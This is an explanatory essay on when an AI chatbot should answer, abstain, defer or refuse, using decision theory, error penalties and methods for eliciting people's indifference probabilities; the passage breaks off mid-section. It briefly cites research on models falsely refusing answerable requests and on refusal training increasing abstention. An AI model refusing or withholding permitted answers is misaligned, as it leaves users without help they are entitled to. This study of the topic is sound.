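# Measuring the value of abstaining, deferring and refusing in AI systems

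## What it means to value not answering

Whether an AI system should answer a question or leave it unanswered depends on how likely its answer is to be right and how bad a wrong answer would be compared with no answer. Researchers have many ways to estimate the likelihood. The comparison is a value judgment, which decision theory, the study of rational choice, can express as the probability of being right at which answering and not answering are equally good.

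Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. The chatbot's best answer is yes, with 70% confidence. It can give that answer, tell her that it doesn't know, send the question to a pharmacist who replies in its place, or decline because its developer does not want it to give personal advice about medicines.

### Abstaining, deferring and refusing

Abstention means giving no answer because the system is unsure which answer is right. Deferral means passing the decision to a person or another system. Refusal means declining a request because fulfilling it may be harmful or improper, whether or not the system could fulfil it.

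Deferral differs from abstention in that someone else answers instead, so the value of sending the woman to the pharmacist depends on how good the pharmacist is. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a system that detects melanoma but does badly on the non-pigmented kind. If the doctor it would defer to is even worse at those cases, the system should make the call itself, despite its uncertainty. The paper also proves that if the second decision-maker does equally well on every case, the problem reduces to the older, simpler one of abstention, in which the system incurs a fixed penalty each time it declines to predict.

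A system refuses for reasons other than uncertainty, such as a rule against giving personal medical advice. That rule would still apply if the chatbot's certainty rose from 70% to 99%, although most of the reason to abstain would disappear. A rough test for telling refusal from abstention is whether the system would still decline if it were sure of the answer.

A hedged answer, such as "probably yes, but I'm not certain", is harder to classify. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention in language models, counts expressions of uncertainty as partial abstention. When valuing outcomes, it makes more sense to treat this reply as an answer, because the woman can act on it and it can turn out to be wrong. Adding "ask your pharmacist" doesn't make it a deferral, since nobody has passed the question to the pharmacist.

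A system asks a clarifying question before choosing whether to answer, abstain, defer or refuse. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses the query "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?", which leaves open which film the user means. A system might know every relevant date and still be unable to reply well. Asking "which one?" takes the user a moment, and once she replies, all four options are still available. If she never replies, she is left without an answer, as she would have been if the system had abstained.

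The reply "I can't help with that" sounds like a refusal, but by the test above it is an abstention if the system gives it because it lacks the knowledge to answer. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how the wording of safety training affects false refusals, splits such replies into a stock statement of non-compliance and a rationale, and only the rationale shows which behaviour has occurred.

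Refusing and abstaining also overlap inside the models. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. In one template, the user asks how to find a phone number. The model can't know the answer if the target is invented, and it shouldn't comply if the target is real and sensitive. Each of these prompts has a near-identical partner that the model can properly answer. The team then trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models. Classifiers trained to tell unsafe prompts from their harmless partners could also tell unanswerable prompts from answerable ones, with 80 to 86% accuracy. In the opposite direction, accuracy was only 58 to 63%, not far above chance. This is some reason to suspect that training a model to refuse more will also make it abstain more, though classifier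 accuracy alone doesn't establish that.

Researchers do not agree on what abstention, deferral and refusal mean. Wen and colleagues define abstention as any refusal to answer, including refusals on grounds of harm. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) uses "refusal" only for requests that a system declines on grounds of safety or ethics. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) treats deferral, rejection and abstention as synonyms. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) uses "epistemic deferral" for replies that begin "Unable to answer from the passage", even though nobody else takes over the decision. Anyone comparing published abstention rates therefore has to check which behaviours each team counted.

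### Confidence, calibration and coverage

Confidence is the probability a system assigns to its answer being right, such as the 70% in the ibuprofen case. The system may state it in words, or researchers may compute it from the probabilities the model gives to its own output or infer it from the model's behaviour or internal activations. These methods can give different numbers for the same answer.

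Calibration is the agreement between a system's confidence and how often it is right. About 70% of the answers a well-calibrated system gives with 70% confidence are correct. Wen and colleagues found that neither computed probabilities nor stated confidence was reliably calibrated, and that stated confidence tended to be too high.

Coverage is the share of questions a system answers instead of abstaining. Imagine a perfectly calibrated system facing 1,000 questions:

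| Confidence | Questions | Right if answered | Wrong if answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 500 | 475 | 25 |
| 70% | 300 | 210 | 90 |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 120 |

If the model answers all 1,000 questions, coverage is 100% and it gets 765 right and 235 wrong. If it answers only when its confidence is above 80%, coverage drops to 50%, and accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 76.5% to 95%. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) traces research on this trade-off from C. K. Chow's work on rejection in 1957 and 1970, through later work on coverage and accuracy, to deferral.

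The cautious policy gives up 290 right answers to avoid 210 wrong ones. That is probably a bad trade for trivia, but it may well be a good one for drug interactions. Better calibration would make the table more trustworthy, but it wouldn't settle whether the trade is good, because the table doesn't show how bad the errors are.

### Utility and gambles

Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a given party. A gamble is an option that yields a better outcome with probability *p* and a worse one otherwise, so answering at 70% confidence is a gamble. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

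Say that for the woman a wrong answer has utility 0, a right answer 1, and no answer 0.8. Then:

Answer: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

Abstain: 0.8

Abstaining is better. If getting no answer had a utility of 0.6, answering would be better, even though she would still rank the three outcomes in the same order. So a ranking of the outcomes is not enough to decide whether to answer.

A number like 0.8 can come from a standard method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates with holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until they have no preference between the two. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up their scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The same method works with a right answer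 in place of Cardiff, no answer in place of Bangkok and a wrong answer in place of Amsterdam. The chance of a right answer at which a person has no preference is their indifference probability, which is 0.8 for the woman above.

The procedure assumes that people judge gambles by expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 what this assumption amounts to. They proved that a party's preferences over gambles fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

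1. Completeness: given any two options, the party prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
2. Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
3. Continuity: if no answer falls between a wrong answer and a right one, then some probability of being right makes the gamble exactly as good as no answer.
4. Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of the same third outcome doesn't change which of them is better. If the woman prefers silence to a 70% answer, she should still prefer it on learning that there is a one-in-ten chance of her phone dying before any reply arrives.

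Continuity matters most here, since without it there may be no indifference probability. It can hold even when the bad outcome is death, though this can look wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people accept some chance of dying in exchange for ten dollars when they cross the road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Still, the actual preferences of people and trained systems can violate the axioms.

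The theorem also fixes how much meaning the numbers carry. If one utility function fits a party's preferences, so does any other that results from multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. Measurement theorists call this an interval scale, and temperature is the familiar example: Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different units, and neither is more correct. Here are the woman's preferences on two scales, where the second is five times the first, minus four:

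| Outcome | Scale A | Scale B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −4 |
| No answer | 0.8 | 0 |
| Right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Answering at 70% (expected) | 0.7 | −0.5 |

Abstaining beats answering on both scales. It is worth 0.8 on scale A and 0 on scale B, but the two scales describe the same preferences, so neither number means anything by itself. The ratio of differences is the same on both scales. The step from a wrong answer to no answer is four fifths of the step from a wrong answer to a right one (0.8 out of 1 on scale A, 4 out of 5 on scale B). The value of abstaining is always a position between a particular right answer and a particular wrong one. If the wrong answer becomes more dangerous, that position changes, even if abstaining is no more or less annoying than before.

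### Whose utility

At least four parties might assign utilities to the outcomes in the ibuprofen case, and there is no reason to expect them to agree. The woman using the chatbot weighs a possible injury against the bother of ringing a pharmacist. The developer weighs lawsuits and bad press against losing customers who get too many "I don't know" replies.

Whoever writes a scoring rule also sets a value on abstaining, perhaps unintentionally. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or a blank. Guessing then never loses points, so the implied indifference probability is zero. Hardly anyone would endorse that for medicine. The model's own choices may match none of these values, whatever its developer intended.

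Utilities can't be added across parties without a further assumption about how to weigh one party against another, because each party's scale has its own zero and unit. The woman and the developer could both have an indifference probability of 0.8, and so agree about when the system should answer, even if she risks a hospital stay and the developer risks a complaint form. Their agreement doesn't mean that the matter is equally important to both.

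In deployed systems, this judgement is often implicit in a setting. The framework of Wen and colleagues scores each query and response for answerability, confidence and fit with human values, and the system withholds its reply if any score is below its threshold. They leave the scoring functions to a system designer. Somebody also has to choose the thresholds, and a confidence threshold of 0.8 implies a judgement about the woman's risks that she may never have made.

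### What a model's utility amounts to

A model's own utility is the oddest of the four. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows one way to estimate it. When a model chooses from a menu by producing a single token, its raw scores for the options (logits) have the same mathematical form as utilities in a standard economic model of choice. The researchers first checked whether the choices were stable enough to interpret the logits this way, then estimated how strongly each model avoids risk. The estimates varied by nearly a factor of four across model families. To test the method, they trained an open-source model to follow a known utility function, and their estimator recovered that function on menus the model had not seen in training.

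That is good evidence that the method can recover a utility function when one exists, but weaker evidence about whether an ordinary model has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports an objection from several philosophers that an agent's choices can fit a utility function without the agent having one, since other combinations of beliefs and values can fit the same choices. A utility estimated in one setting also may not govern behaviour in another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) treats this as something to test, and cites earlier work in which measured values did not turn into behavioural commitments.

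Saying that a model values not answering at 0.8 means only that, over some range of questions, it chooses between answering and abstaining as if it were maximising expected utility and not answering had a utility of 0.8. We can't infer from this whether the model experiences anything.

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, discusses a study by Ren and colleagues, who showed models pairs of conversation transcripts, formatted as though the models had taken part, and asked which conversation had made them happier. They fitted utilities to the replies and described the result as functional pleasure and pain, while staying agnostic about consciousness. Williams objects that this evidence does not adequately distinguish pleasant or unpleasant states from plain preferences, value judgements or role-play. That objection seems right, and it applies more strongly to a choice between answering and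 abstaining, where the model isn't asked about happiness.

Belief and desire are separate from feeling. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents can have both beliefs and desires on some philosophical accounts, which define mental states by dispositions or by their role in a larger system. A reader who accepts one of those accounts may want to call the 0.8 a fact about what the model wants, but that would not change the number or how it is measured.

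## The indifference probability

The woman asking about ibuprofen had an indifference probability of 0.8, and she also assigned a utility of 0.8 to getting no answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two numbers must be equal on this scale, as a line of algebra shows.

### Deriving the number

Give a right answer utility 1 and a wrong answer utility 0. If the system is right with probability *p*, the expected utility of answering is

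*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Abstaining has utility u(abstain) whatever *p* is, so answering and abstaining are equally good exactly when *p* = u(abstain). This value of *p* is the indifference probability, *p*\*. Answering is better when *p* is above *p*\*, and abstaining is better when it is below.

On a scale with other endpoints, setting the two expected utilities equal and solving for *p* gives

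*p*\* = (u(abstain) − u(wrong)) / (u(right) − u(wrong))

This is the ratio of differences that came out the same on both of the woman's scales, so the formula gives 0.8 on either.

The formula only gives a probability if the value of abstaining falls between the values of a right answer and a wrong one. Someone who doesn't want to know the result of a genetic test may prefer silence even to a right answer. The formula then gives a number above 1, so no amount of confidence would justify answering. If a user prefers even a wrong answer to none, the formula gives a number below 0, and the system should always answer.

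### Chow's rule

Engineers have used this threshold since the 1950s. Chow (1957) was designing machines that recognise characters, and allowed them to reject a character instead of guessing. He used weights for errors, rejections and correct recognitions to work out which machine would have the lowest expected risk. He left the designer to supply the weights.

In the usual modern version, an error has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and a rejection has a loss of *c*. Answering with confidence *p* has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so the machine should answer when 1 − *p* is less than *c*, or when *p* is greater than 1 − *c*. With losses treated as negative utilities, the general formula gives the same threshold, (−*c* + 1) / (0 + 1) = 1 − *c*. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the same rule, which is to abstain when the expected risk of predicting exceeds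 the loss from rejecting.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case where the rejection cost *c* is 0.2, so the machine answers when its confidence is above 0.8. The machine can follow this rule without an exact probability, since it answers whether its confidence is 0.88 or 0.96. If there are only two possible answers, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the machine should never reject when *c* is above 0.5.

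Chow also considered fixing the share of characters the machine rejects and minimising errors on the rest. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. A hospital with enough staff to review a tenth of its scans could set a threshold this way without deciding how bad a missed tumour is. The threshold would still imply a value of *c*, which the hospital might not be willing to defend.

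The cost of rejecting can also vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as *c*(*x*), where *x* is the input, and the threshold becomes 1 − *c*(*x*). At three in the morning the woman can't ring her pharmacist, so getting no answer is worse for her and the threshold should drop.

The costs of errors vary as well. Perello Nieto, in *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making*, gives this table of costs, in which a negative cost is a gain:

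| | Predict class 1 | Predict class 2 | Abstain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth is class 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Truth is class 2 | 9 | −3 | 2 |

Applying the general formula to each prediction separately gives an indifference probability of 7/9 (about 0.78) for predicting class 1 and 8/13 (about 0.62) for predicting class 2. So one system can need two thresholds even though the penalty for abstaining is always the same. The ibuprofen question is probably similar. A wrong "yes" could injure the woman, while a wrong "no" leaves her with a headache, so the chatbot should be surer before answering "yes" than before answering "no".

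### Thresholds and penalties

Test designers usually prefer to set a penalty rather than a threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes adding an instruction to test questions: answer only if you are more than *t* confident, since a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The threshold is *t*, and the error penalty, λ, is *t*/(1 − *t*).

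The penalty λ is set so that the expected score from answering, *p* − λ(1 − *p*), is zero when *p* = *t*. This gives λ = *t*/(1 − *t*), or equivalently *t* = λ/(1 + λ). With no penalty, the threshold is 0. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), an evaluation of systems that retrieve documents before answering, uses a penalty of 4, which puts the threshold at 4/5.

| *t* | λ | λ if *t* is 0.02 lower | λ if *t* is 0.02 higher |
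| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 32 | none |

(*Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

λ is the number of right answers it takes to make up for one wrong one. At *t* = 0.5, one right answer makes up for one error. At *t* = 0.99 it takes 99.

The last two columns show how an error of 0.02 in measuring the indifference probability, *t*, changes λ. The error has little effect on λ at *t* = 0.5. At 0.9, λ can fall anywhere between 7.3 and 11.5. At 0.99, the error can cut λ to a third or push *t* past 1, where no penalty can be calculated. The effect grows because the slope of λ with respect to *t* is 1/(1 − *t*)², which is 4 at *t* = 0.5, 100 at 0.9 and 10,000 at 0.99.

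Whether an error in the indifference probability matters depends on what the number is for. A small error does little harm when a chatbot uses the number to decide whether to answer. Suppose the woman's true indifference probability is 0.9 and the chatbot uses 0.88. It makes the wrong choice only when its confidence falls between the two, and the expected loss is then at most 0.02 of the difference in value between a wrong answer and a right one.

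Using λ to compare whole systems is riskier. Suppose system A gets 900 questions right and 60 wrong and leaves 40 blank, while system B gets 700 right and 35 wrong and leaves 265 blank. A has 200 more right answers and 25 more errors, so A is better if λ is below 8 and B is better if it is above. If we measure an indifference probability of 0.9, give or take 0.02, λ could be anywhere from about 7.3 to 11.5, so we can't tell which system to buy.

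### The same threshold for belief

Philosophers reached the same formula by asking when to believe something. William James argued in the 1890s that anyone seeking knowledge has two aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors. A person could achieve the first by believing everything and the second by believing nothing, so they need a way to trade the two off.

Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, quantifies the trade-off by scoring a true belief as R, a false one as −W, and having no belief either way as 0. The expected score for believing a claim with probability *p* is R*p* − W(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is greater than W/(R + W). If R is 1 and W is λ, this threshold is λ/(1 + λ), the same as the one from the scoring rule. Easwaran credits James with the idea that R and W are basic features of a person's "passional nature", which make one person quick to commit and another agnostic.

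A special case is older. According to *How inaccurate is your total doxastic state?* (2014), Carl Hempel noticed that if R and W are equal, the threshold is 0.5. Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, sets the value of a true belief at 1 and of a false one at −2, and gets 2/3. ("Lockeans" hold that you should believe a claim just when you are sufficiently confident of it.)

Dorst assumes that a false belief loses more than a true one gains, and Easwaran assumes that it loses at least as much. Otherwise you could raise your total score by believing both a claim and its opposite, since one of them must be true. This reason doesn't apply to a chatbot that can give only one reply. A threshold below 0.5 can then be sensible, such as 0.3 in a pub quiz.

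Dorst also argues that the threshold depends on the question. Suppose Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and 520 other people hold one each. If asked who will win, most of us would say "I think Steve will", though he will probably lose. But if a study gave a 90% chance that a new fundamental particle exists, we wouldn't yet say we think it exists. Dorst's explanation is that asking "who?" lowers the penalty for a wrong guess. When the penalty falls from 2 to 0.923, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 0.48, which Steve's chance of winning just meets. The examples are good evidence that thresholds move, but weaker evidence of how far, because Dorst chose 0.923 to fit the case. If he is right, it makes little sense to speak of a person's indifference probability without saying what the question is and why someone is asking it.

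Isaac Levi had earlier treated belief as a decision problem in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). *The value of truth and the value of information* (2006) describes his two basic values as truth and information. On this view, suspending judgement risks no error but forgoes information. But Levi doesn't end up with a simple threshold. Dorst says this is because Levi requires a person to believe whatever follows from their other beliefs. With a threshold of 0.8, someone could believe each of two independent claims at 0.85 but not the claim that both are true, which has a probability of 0.72. Levi's requirement forbids that combination, but Easwaran allows it. His title character is an author who believes every claim in her book and also believes that the book contains a mistake somewhere.

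Chatbots face the author's problem whenever they write a long reply. If a reply contains 20 independent statements, each with a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 82%. With an indifference probability of 0.9, the chatbot should include every statement if each is judged separately, but should not send the reply if it is judged as a whole. Which way to judge it depends on how errors cause harm. In a list of film dates, each error does a small, separate harm, so it makes sense to judge the dates one by one, but in a computer program one error can make the whole program fail, so the relevant probability is that the whole program is right.

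### Errors of different severity

So far we have treated a wrong answer as a single outcome, but the woman's chatbot could be wrong in ways that give her an upset stomach, put her in hospital for a week or kill her. Asking her directly how sure the chatbot must be when an error would be fatal doesn't help much, because she would have to tell 99.99% from 99.999%, and λ is ten times larger at the second figure.

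Chaining breaks the question into easier ones. Each gamble uses the previous gamble's bad outcome as its sure thing:

| For certain | Or a gamble between | Indifferent when the chance of a right answer is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No answer | A right answer and an upset stomach | 0.5 |
| An upset stomach | A right answer and a week in hospital | 0.98 |
| A week in hospital | A right answer and death | 0.999 |

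The replies can be combined by measuring each outcome's loss, meaning how far it falls below a right answer. If she is indifferent at probability *q*, the sure outcome's loss is (1 − *q*) times the loss of the gamble's bad outcome. Getting no answer is therefore half as bad as an upset stomach, which is 0.02 times as bad as a week in hospital, which is 0.001 times as bad as death. This means that getting no answer is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 times as bad as a week in hospital and 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 times as bad as death. So the indifference probability is 0.5 if an error would cause an upset stomach, 0.99 if it would cause a week in hospital and 0.99999 if it would be fatal. The corresponding error penalties are 1, 99 and 99,999.

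In practice, the chatbot can't predict which kind of error it will make. For example, wrong answers about painkillers might lead to an upset stomach 90% of the time, a week in hospital 9.9% of the time and death 0.1% of the time. If the loss from giving no answer is set to 1, the losses from these errors are 2, 100 and 100,000. The average loss from an error is 0.9 × 2 + 0.099 × 100 + 0.001 × 100,000 = 111.7, so the indifference probability is 1 − 1/111.7, or about 0.991. Only one error in a thousand leads to death, but deaths account for 100 of the 111.7. Leaving them out would lower the indifference probability to about 0.91.

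Chaining multiplies mistakes. If the woman's last reply should have been 0.9985 or 0.9995, the penalty for a fatal error would be about 67,000 or 200,000 instead of about 100,000. We can partly check for mistakes by skipping a link. Her replies imply that she should be indifferent between no answer and a 99% chance of avoiding a week in hospital. If we ask her directly and she says 95%, either she misjudged one of the gambles or she doesn't evaluate gambles by expected utility.

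### What the number measures

It is tempting to say that an indifference probability of 0.8 just is the value of abstaining, on a scale where a wrong answer is 0 and a right answer is 1. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The party judges gambles by expected utility.
2. We know the probability of being right that the party was acting on when it was indifferent.
3. A right answer and a wrong answer each have a fixed utility, with abstaining somewhere between them.
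4. Abstaining has the same utility whether the withheld answer would have been right or wrong.

If all four hold, the algebra at the start of the section does the rest. But they can fail separately, with different results.

People who distort probabilities, say by treating 90% as if it were 80%, don't satisfy the expected utility premise. Their indifference probability reflects how they weigh probabilities as well as how much they value not answering. With a language model, we often don't know its confidence. A model that stops answering when its stated confidence drops to 80% might be behaving as though its chance of being right were 60%, in which case 0.8 isn't its indifference probability. A party may also have no indifference point.

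Fixed utilities for right and wrong answers are a simplification, as the painkiller errors show. Using an average is harmless as long as the mix of errors is the same at every level of confidence, but it may not be. A chatbot could be least confident about unusual drugs, where errors could also be the most dangerous. In that case the average error does more harm at 70% confidence than at 95%, and a threshold based on the overall average will be wrong.

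### Is abstaining one outcome?

The premise that abstaining has the same value whether or not the withheld answer was right gets less attention, and it looks false for the ibuprofen question. Suppose the chatbot's best answer is "yes, you can take it", but it abstains and she doesn't take the ibuprofen. If the answer was right, she has had a headache all evening needlessly. If it was wrong, she has avoided a dangerous combination, and her only loss is that she wasn't told about the danger.

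Let silence be worth 0.5 when the answer would have been right and 0.9 when it would have been wrong. Abstaining is now a gamble too, with expected utility 0.5*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*). Answering is still worth *p*. The two are equal when

*p* = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64

Someone who measured this woman's indifference probability correctly and accepted all four premises would conclude that abstaining is worth 0.64 to her. But no outcome in the example has that utility, and abstaining has an expected utility of 0.64 only when confidence is 0.64. At 30% confidence it is worth 0.78, and at 90% confidence it is worth 0.54. The 0.64 is a weighted average of two values, that of abstaining when the answer would have been right and that of abstaining when it would have been wrong. Many other pairs of values also give 0.64. For example, abstaining could be worth 0.8 in the first case and 0.36 in the second,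 although a person with those values would be a very different user.

The general formula needs two values for abstaining. Write a₁ for its utility when the answer would have been right and a₂ for its utility when the answer would have been wrong:

*p*\* = (a₂ − u(wrong)) / ((a₂ − u(wrong)) + (u(right) − a₁))

In an example of this kind, Perello Nieto changes one entry in the earlier cost table, so that abstaining still costs 2 when the truth is class 1 but gains 1 when the truth is class 2. The indifference probability rises from 0.78 to 0.83 for predicting class 1 and from 0.62 to 0.80 for predicting class 2. A system that assigns class 2 a probability of 0.70 should answer under the original costs and abstain under the new ones.

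Dorst defends the premise for beliefs, arguing that suspending judgement about a truth is no better or worse than suspending judgement about a falsehood. This is plausible if only accuracy matters, because someone with no belief on a matter is neither accurate nor inaccurate about it. The defence doesn't help with the woman, who has a headache in one case and little to complain about in the other.

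Easwaran works out a better reply for belief, disbelief and suspended judgement. Comparisons between sets of attitudes stay the same if we add a constant to the value of every attitude towards a true claim, and a possibly different constant for false claims, because the number of true claims under consideration is fixed. We can therefore always choose the constants so that suspended judgement scores 0.

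The same adjustment works for the woman's utilities. We subtract 0.5 from each utility in the case where the chatbot would have been right, and 0.9 from each in the case where it would have been wrong. Silence then scores 0 in both cases, a right answer scores 0.5 and a wrong one scores −0.9. The error penalty is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which gives a threshold of 1.8/2.8 ≈ 0.64, the same as before. A chatbot with that threshold will do what the woman wants at every level of confidence, so the premise is unnecessary for deciding when to answer.

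The penalty of 1.8 is how much worse a wrong answer is than silence when the answer would have been wrong, divided by how much better a right answer is than silence when the answer would have been right. This ratio is well defined, and an indifference probability measures it, even if silence has a different value in each case. But we can read 0.64 as the value of silence only if that value is the same in both cases, and rescaling doesn't remove this condition.

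This causes trouble when the value of abstaining depends on what the system would have said. Suppose a developer dislikes it when a model withholds a right answer, and so values an abstention at 0.5 if the model would have been right and 0.9 if it would have been wrong. Two models abstain on the same 100 questions. The first would have been right on 80 of them and the second on 20, so the developer values the first model's abstentions at 58 in total and the second's at 82. Any scoring rule that gives 0 for abstaining treats the two as equal. Easwaran's rescaling relied on a fixed number of true claims, but here the number of right answers withheld differs between the models.

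The premise that silence is a single outcome can at least be tested. An experimenter could offer the woman a choice between getting no answer and some fixed nuisance, such as waiting an hour for a pharmacist who will certainly be right, and then change the chatbot's confidence. If silence is a single outcome to her, the longest wait she would accept to avoid it should be the same at 30% confidence as at 90%. If she would wait longer at 90%, because she thinks she is probably missing a right answer, silence has more than one value to her, and finding those values takes at least two measurements.

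## Asking people for their indifference probability

Suppose the team behind the ibuprofen chatbot has to decide how sure the chatbot must be before it answers. If we ask team members for a percentage, someone who says "90%" may only mean "pretty sure". In a standard gamble, the method illustrated earlier with holidays, an interviewer asks team members to make choices instead.

### Running a standard gamble

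The team first has to agree on a description of the outcomes, since one member may picture a wrong answer as an upset stomach and another as a death. For example, they could agree that a right answer lets the user act at once, no answer means she has to ring a pharmacist in the morning, and a wrong answer leads to an upset stomach nine times in ten and a week in hospital one time in ten. The interviewer also tells them to take the stated chances as accurate. Otherwise, a member who distrusts the chatbot's confidence will give a higher indifference probability, which will reflect her distrust as well as her values.

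One member then makes four choices:

| Chance that the answer is right | Her choice | Her indifference probability is between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Abstain | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | Abstain | 0.75 and 1 |
| 0.875 | Answer | 0.75 and 0.875 |
| 0.8125 | Abstain | 0.8125 and 0.875 |

Each question uses the midpoint of the remaining range, a procedure called bisection. After four questions, the error penalty, λ, is between 4.3 and 7. Three more questions would narrow the range of probabilities to less than 0.01, if she can tell an 84% chance from an 85% one. Rephrasing the chances as "16 wrong answers in every 100" may help.

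Bisection can't recover from an early mistake. If a respondent's true indifference probability is 0.72 and she carelessly picks "abstain" at 0.75, every later question will be above 0.75. The interviewer can catch this by repeating some questions in a different order.

Respondents often make mistakes. In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) used four-choice bisection to measure how 97 students valued various states of ill health. At least once, 29 of the students gave one state a lower value than another, even though it was better in some respects and worse in none. A respondent may also decline to choose, which isn't the same as being indifferent.

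### Other ways to ask

The certainty-equivalent method keeps the gamble fixed and varies the sure outcome. It needs a sure outcome that can be varied by degree, such as the length of a wait for a pharmacist who will certainly be right. The interviewer might offer an instant answer with an 80% chance of being right, and ask how long a wait for the pharmacist would be equally good. If the member says an hour, a right answer after an hour has a utility of 0.8. If she also thinks that getting no answer is as bad as waiting an hour for the right one, then no answer has a utility of 0.8.

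One version uses only even chances, which are easier to think about. The interviewer finds the wait that the respondent considers as good as a 50:50 gamble between a right answer now and a wrong one, and gives it a utility of 0.5. The interviewer then repeats the question with a 50:50 gamble between that wait and a right answer now to find the wait with a utility of 0.75, and so on. However, an error in the first reply affects all the later ones.

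The standard gamble and the certainty equivalent both rely on people handling probabilities correctly. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown*, proposed a trade-off method that doesn't. For the chatbot, it could go like this:

1. The member chooses between two pharmacist services, without knowing whether the pharmacy will be quiet or busy. Service A involves no wait if it is quiet and nine hours if it is busy. Service B involves a wait of *w* if it is quiet and eight hours if it is busy.
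2. The interviewer varies *w* until she is indifferent. Say this happens at 30 minutes.
3. The interviewer changes service A's quiet-day wait from zero to 30 minutes and repeats the question. Say she is now indifferent when *w* is 70 minutes.
4. Further rounds give waits of two hours, three and a quarter hours and five hours.

Each increase in the quiet-day wait exactly offsets the same benefit, a busy-day wait of eight hours instead of nine. If *q* is the probability of a quiet day, the first two replies give

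*q* × (u(0) − u(30)) = (1 − *q*) × (u(8 h) − u(9 h))

*q* × (u(30) − u(70)) = (1 − *q*) × (u(8 h) − u(9 h))

The right-hand sides are the same, so u(0) − u(30) = u(30) − u(70), whatever *q* is. This holds even if the member misjudges *q*, as long as she misjudges it the same way each time.

She now has a scale with five equal steps. If getting no answer is as bad as a 30-minute wait, it is one step below a right answer, and if a wrong answer is as bad as a five-hour wait, it is five steps below. No answer is then four fifths of the way up from a wrong answer to a right one, so her indifference probability is 0.8, even though she never had to think about an 80% chance.

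The trade-off method needs more questions, and each involves comparing two gambles. It also fails if no wait, however long, is as bad as a wrong answer. Wakker and Deneffe similarly had to drop four people from an experiment on lifespans because no lifespan was long enough to make them indifferent in the last question.

Direct rating is much quicker. We tell the member that a wrong answer scores 0 and a right answer scores 100, and ask what score no answer should get. A rating of 60 would imply a threshold of 0.6 if her ratings matched her utilities. However, Wakker and Deneffe point out that even someone who follows expected utility perfectly has no reason to give ratings that match. Her ratings should put the outcomes in the right order, but the spacing between them could be anything, and the threshold depends on that spacing.

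None of these methods gives people much reason to answer carefully. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed a remedy in 1964. In their method, a respondent names the lowest price at which she would sell a gamble, and the experimenter draws a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells for the amount offered. Otherwise, she plays the gamble. Her stated price affects whether she sells but not how much she is paid for the gamble, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

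The same method works with probabilities. The member states the lowest chance of a right answer that she would accept, and the experimenter draws a chance at random. If the drawn chance is at least as high as her figure, she gets the gamble, which is an answer with that chance of being right. Otherwise she gets no answer. Suppose her true figure is 0.8 but she says 0.9. If the draw is 0.85, she gets no answer, worth 0.8 to her, instead of a gamble worth 0.85.

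However, the incentive to answer truthfully is weak. Saying 0.9 instead of 0.8 only matters when the draw falls between the two, which happens a tenth of the time. She then loses, on average, 0.05 of the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer, so her expected loss is 0.005 of that difference. If the difference is worth €20 to her, exaggerating costs her ten cents on average. Experimenters also can't inflict serious harm for a wrong answer, so the method suits questions about film dates better than questions about drug interactions.

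### How far the methods disagree

The standard gamble, the certainty equivalent and the trade-off method should all give the same number for someone who follows expected utility and makes no mistakes. Wakker and Deneffe tested this by using all three methods on the same people.

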